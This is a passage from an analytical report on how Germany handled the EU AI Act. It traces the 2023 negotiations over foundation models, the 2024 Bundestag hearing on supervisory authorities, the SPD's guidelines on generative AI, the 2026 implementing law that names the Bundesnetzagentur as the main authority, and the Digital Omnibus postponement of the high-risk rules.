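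Three days later, Marvi asked Brantner in the committee how she judged the outcome, given that the three governments had initially not wanted foundation models in the Act. Brantner said the government had never wanted to keep the models out, but had wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones, and that the deal had adopted exactly this approach for models without systemic risk. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU thought that most of the joint paper had failed to make it into the result. Brantner disagreed and said the paper had made a very noticeable difference. Both she and Meyer-Cabri stressed repeatedly that they had not yet seen the complete text.

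The adopted Act makes it possible to check these claims:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, in two tiers |
| Duties in the law | Risk management, data checks, testing, documentation | Model cards | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; testing and risk reduction only in the upper tier |
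| Role of codes | No central role | Set the standards for developers | Help providers show that they comply |
| Fines | Yes | None at first | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

Marvi and Zorn were right about the legal force of the rules. The duties in both tiers come from the law, and the Commission can fine providers that break them. A provider must show that it complies, either by following a code of practice or in another way. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in July 2025 but still had to meet the same duties. Under the joint paper, the code itself would have contained most of the rules.

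Brantner was right that the lower tier is much lighter than Parliament wanted. Most general-purpose models are not subject to the risk management and data checks of Article 28b, and much of the required documentation resembles the model cards in the joint paper. Meyer-Cabri's claim that the German initiative led to less regulation in this area than Parliament had planned is therefore plausible, although Spain and the Commission also worked on compromises, and their influence is hard to separate from Germany's.

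Her account of the government's original position is less convincing. The joint paper proposed codes of conduct for all foundation models, including the most powerful, and the three governments had opposed Spain's tiered approach. In the adopted Act, codes of practice also apply to both tiers, including models with systemic risk. Germany got lighter rules for most models, but the largest ones face binding safety duties that the joint paper would have left to codes of conduct.

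## The adopted Act and its enforcement in Germany, 2024 to 2026

The December 2023 deal still needed the member states' approval, and until the end of January 2024 it was unclear whether Germany would give it. Volker Wissing, the FDP digital minister, had preferred codes of conduct and was withholding his consent. When German coalition partners disagree about an EU law, the government usually abstains, which has the same effect in the Council as a vote against. France also had reservations, so a German abstention could have endangered the Act.

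The coalition settled its dispute a few days before the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. In *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*, Marvi and Zorn (2024) said on the same day that they were relieved to see the government united behind the Act. They recalled that the SPD group had pushed early for extensive bans on biometric surveillance, but they accepted the compromises because they thought it would be fatal to throw away the results of years of negotiation. Zimmermann did not sign the release, so it is evidence of the group's view of the finished Act, not of his own.

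Marvi and Zorn also called staffing Germany's national supervisory authority one of their most pressing issues. They wanted Germany to use the Act's leeway to set stricter rules for the workplace, social services and remote biometric identification.

### What the Act leaves to the member states

The member states have to organise most of the Act's enforcement. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves the testing bodies that certify some of these systems. Each must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox and set rules on penalties within the Act's limits, which reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. The Commission supervises the general-purpose models.

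Kilian Groß, the Commission official responsible for AI policy, told a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 May 2024 that EU countries can still restrict how people use AI, for example in the workplace (*Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). They cannot add requirements for the products themselves, because a company must be able to sell the same system everywhere in the EU. Germany could therefore forbid employers to use certain monitoring software, but could not require an additional German certificate for it.

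Zimmermann was a member of the committee but asked no questions at the hearing. Marvi and Zorn spoke for the SPD.

### One authority or many

Germany already had several hundred market surveillance authorities, most of them run by the states, for products such as toys, chemicals and electrical equipment. Marvi asked Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, which tasks a central authority should take over from the existing ones.

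Fetic recommended a central office for complaints and for contact with the EU. Otherwise, anyone complaining about an AI system would first have to find the right state authority, which might interpret the law differently from the authority in a neighbouring state. Lina Ehrig of the consumer association vzbv wanted the central office to stay responsible for a complaint until the end, so that consumers would not be passed back and forth.

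Companies had a similar interest. Robert Kilian, a board member of the industry association KI Bundesverband, pointed to data protection, which the German states mostly enforce themselves. Founders had told him that the authorities in Berlin and Hamburg were noticeably more demanding than those in Munich or Baden-Württemberg. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association asked what would happen if two or three authorities with a say in the same product disagreed.

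Supporters of specialised authorities argued that these bodies knew their sectors. Kilian wanted the financial supervisor BaFin to remain in charge of banks, which have had to validate and test their credit risk models for years. Fetic made the same argument about medical devices, saying their rules were already complicated enough. Patrick Glauner, the AI professor who had criticised the draft in 2022, did not believe that a single AI authority could judge both farming equipment and industrial machines.

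These positions were easier to combine than they sound, since almost everyone wanted a central contact point and almost no one wanted to take responsibility for the banks away from BaFin. The constitution was a harder problem. David Roth-Isigkeit, a law professor in Speyer, said that the federal government could take over market surveillance completely or leave it to the states, but that a federal AI centre working with state authorities would unlawfully mix federal and state administration. He favoured a purely federal solution. He said his colleague Mario Martini wanted a treaty between the states because a federal authority might otherwise supervise how state offices use AI.

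The committee also discussed which authority should lead. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, already coordinated enforcement of the EU's law on online platforms. The data protection authorities knew more about fundamental rights but, as Fetic noted, had little experience with testing products. She considered both options workable and warned only against founding a new authority, which would take longer than the twelve months available. She also called for enough funding from the start and pointed out that BaFin spends several hundred million euros a year. BaFin supervises an entire financial sector, so its budget is a poor guide to what AI supervision needs.

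Glauner reminded the committee that sandboxes do not lower the Act's requirements and only allow the authority to refrain from imposing fines. Büttner-Thiel wanted the authority to separate its advisers from its inspectors, because a start-up is unlikely to speak openly to someone looking for its mistakes.

### The leeway on biometrics and work

Marvi and Zorn had wanted to use the Act's leeway on biometric identification, and the hearing gave them legal arguments for doing so. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch argued that live and retrospective identification intimidate people in the same way, and that the Act does not define when "retrospective" begins. He thought German law permitted neither and that the implementing law should say so clearly. Roth-Isigkeit agreed that the existing legal bases were no longer usable. He thought the federal government could ban identification by private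 companies at any time, for example in the Federal Data Protection Act. A ban on police use would be more complicated because the states are responsible for preventing threats to public safety.

When Zorn asked about work, Oliver Suchy of the trade union confederation DGB said that works councils often hear about new AI systems only after management has decided to buy them. He wanted employers to have to assess the consequences with their staff beforehand, and he wanted a separate law on employee data. He conceded that the DGB did not yet have a finished legal text.

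The traffic light coalition never used this leeway, and the implementing law of 2026 mainly covers authorities, their cooperation, fines and support for companies.

### The SPD's guidelines of June 2024

In June 2024 the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion adopted *Leitlinien zur Nutzung von generativer KI in der parlamentarischen Arbeit* (2024), a paper consisting mostly of guidelines for its own members and staff. It names no authors, so it cannot be attributed to Zimmermann. The paper welcomes the Act and its risk-based approach, and presents the guidelines as a way to bridge the two to three years until all of the Act's duties apply.

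The group sensibly advises members and staff not to enter personal or confidential information into public chatbots, and to use them mainly for texts that do not depend on facts or for subjects they already know well, since the models tend to invent information.

Some passages of the paper went beyond what the Act requires. The group wanted authors and artists to share in the income from AI systems trained on their works. The paper also cites an investigative report in *Time* magazine that workers in Kenya had filtered disturbing texts for OpenAI for no more than two dollars an hour. Marvi had raised the same problem in the committee a year earlier. The group was cautious about the Act's labelling rules as a remedy for disinformation, because people with bad intentions can ignore them or remove a watermark. It also wanted to strengthen media literacy, a position similar to Zimmermann's 2021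 argument for digital education.

### The implementing law

Germany had to name its authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. By then Zimmermann had been out of parliament for four months, and the SPD was governing with the CDU/CSU under Chancellor Friedrich Merz. The new digital ministry (BMDS)'s draft, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), dates from September, after the deadline. The cabinet approved the bill on 11 February 2026, according to Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026).

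The Bundestag passed the implementing law late in the evening of 11 June with the votes of CDU/CSU and SPD (heise online, *Bundestag passes AI law*). AfD, Greens and Left voted against it. The law also needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. In March, the Bundesrat had asked for changes to the clause that distributes responsibilities (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). An attempt to send the law to the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) dates the Bundesrat's consent to 10 July and the law's publication to 28 July. The law entered into force the next day.

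Bundesnetzagentur (2026) lists the agency's main roles as market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office. It also advises companies, runs at least one sandbox and hosts a centre that supports the other authorities. But it shares the supervision of AI systems:

- BaFin is responsible for AI directly connected with the financial services it supervises.
- Existing product safety authorities remain responsible for AI in many of the products they already check.
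- An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur, known as UKIM, supervises particularly sensitive uses such as law enforcement and migration.
- The states name their own authorities to supervise their public bodies.

The result is close to what most experts had recommended in 2024, except on the role of the states, where the law does not establish real central control. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the agency's centre can offer training and non-binding recommendations on how to check AI systems. A committee of federal and state authorities is supposed to keep their practice consistent.

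Bitkom (2026) welcomed the law but warned that the states could interpret it in 16 different ways if they did not work together, and called for binding mechanisms. Such mechanisms would probably be difficult under the constitution, given Roth-Isigkeit's warning about mixed administration. The risk of differing interpretations is limited because the states mainly supervise AI in their own offices. A company that sells hiring software to private employers usually deals with the Bundesnetzagentur. If it also sells the software to a state ministry, a second authority may examine it.

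### The objections

The opposition parties rejected the law for nearly opposite reasons. The AfD criticised its annual costs of 49 million euros, the 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and the division of responsibility among six federal and 16 state authorities, and called the result a bloated bureaucracy. The states bear about two thirds of the 49 million euros. According to the government's bill, the agency's own additional costs are about 6.2 million euros a year.

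The Greens considered the supervision too weak and understaffed. According to the Bundestag, CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD rejected their separate motion for enough posts at the agency in committee. The Greens also accused the government of presenting its bill far too late. That is true of the Merz government, but the Greens had run the economics ministry, one of the two ministries in charge of the preparations, until spring 2025.

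The Left welcomed the new structures in principle and had only abstained in the committee. It doubted that the UKIM chamber was independent enough, because the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur also run it. This objection is serious because UKIM is meant to supervise the state's own uses of AI, and the Bundesnetzagentur is part of the federal administration. The data protection authorities, which are independent of the government, had asked to supervise the most sensitive systems, but the coalition did not agree.

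The SPD's rapporteur was now Carolin Wagner. Her group pointed to improvements the coalition had made in the committee. The government must review the authorities' work after 18 months, and the digital committee will consult experts and civil society twice a year. Critics had wanted an independent advisory council instead. The review may also come too soon to be of much use, because it is due by late January 2028, less than two months after most of the high-risk rules begin to apply.

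Two of Zimmermann's demands from April 2022 came up again in the final debate. The Greens wanted to rule out live and retrospective biometric identification in public spaces and to create a public register of the AI systems the federal administration uses. The SPD voted against their resolution in committee. The resolution contained 21 demands, and governing parties rarely support opposition motions, so the vote does not prove that the SPD opposed each one. But the SPD did not put either of Zimmermann's two demands into the law. The only register the law creates, which the EU Act requires, covers AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, and is closed to the public.

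### An early authority, four years later

Zimmermann and Marvi had asked for a national authority early, before the Act was finished. Germany got one on 29 July 2026, four days short of a year after the deadline. The demand failed, and two SPD-backed coalitions share the responsibility. The traffic light coalition did not set up an authority in the nine months between the February 2024 approval and the coalition's collapse, and the next coalition took nine months after entering office to get a bill through cabinet.

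The delay mattered most for the prohibited practices, which had been illegal since February 2025. For almost a year after the deadline, Germany had no authority with the powers to investigate them under the Act. The delay mattered less for high-risk systems, because the EU also postponed the rules for them. As late as March 2026, however, Kilian (2026) told the committee that the high-risk rules would apply from August unless the EU changed the date, and described considerable uncertainty among European technology companies.

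### The Digital Omnibus and industrial AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it entered into force two days before the German law. It postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The main argument for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. Kilian had told the committee in 2024 that companies would need them by the autumn of 2025 at the latest, since most had no experience with such assessments. A company can hardly prove it meets a requirement if nobody has worked out how to test for it. But the postponement disadvantages the people the rules are supposed to protect. Until December 2027, for example, a provider can sell hiring software without meeting the Act's requirements for training data and human oversight.

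Chancellor Merz has called for exempting industrial AI from the Act. The Omnibus does this only for machinery, and only in part. Under the original Act, AI used as a safety component in a machine could be high-risk and would then have had to meet the Act's requirements directly, in addition to those of EU machinery law. The Omnibus moves machinery into a group of products, already including cars and aircraft, for which the EU writes the AI requirements into the law on the product itself. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add such requirements for machines.

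A manufacturer of industrial robots will therefore follow one set of rules instead of two, but its AI will still be regulated. How much the requirements change in substance depends on what the Commission writes. Lifts and pressure equipment remain in the first group, so the Omnibus is far from a general exemption for industry.

In the committee's final debate on the German law, the Left demanded that the government oppose any postponement or weakening of AI rules in Brussels. The SPD's statement, as summarised by the Bundestag, did not cover the Omnibus or industrial AI. The SPD and CDU/CSU groups amended the German law to fit the new rules for machinery. The Council had already approved those rules in principle, so the amendment does not show that the SPD had wanted them.
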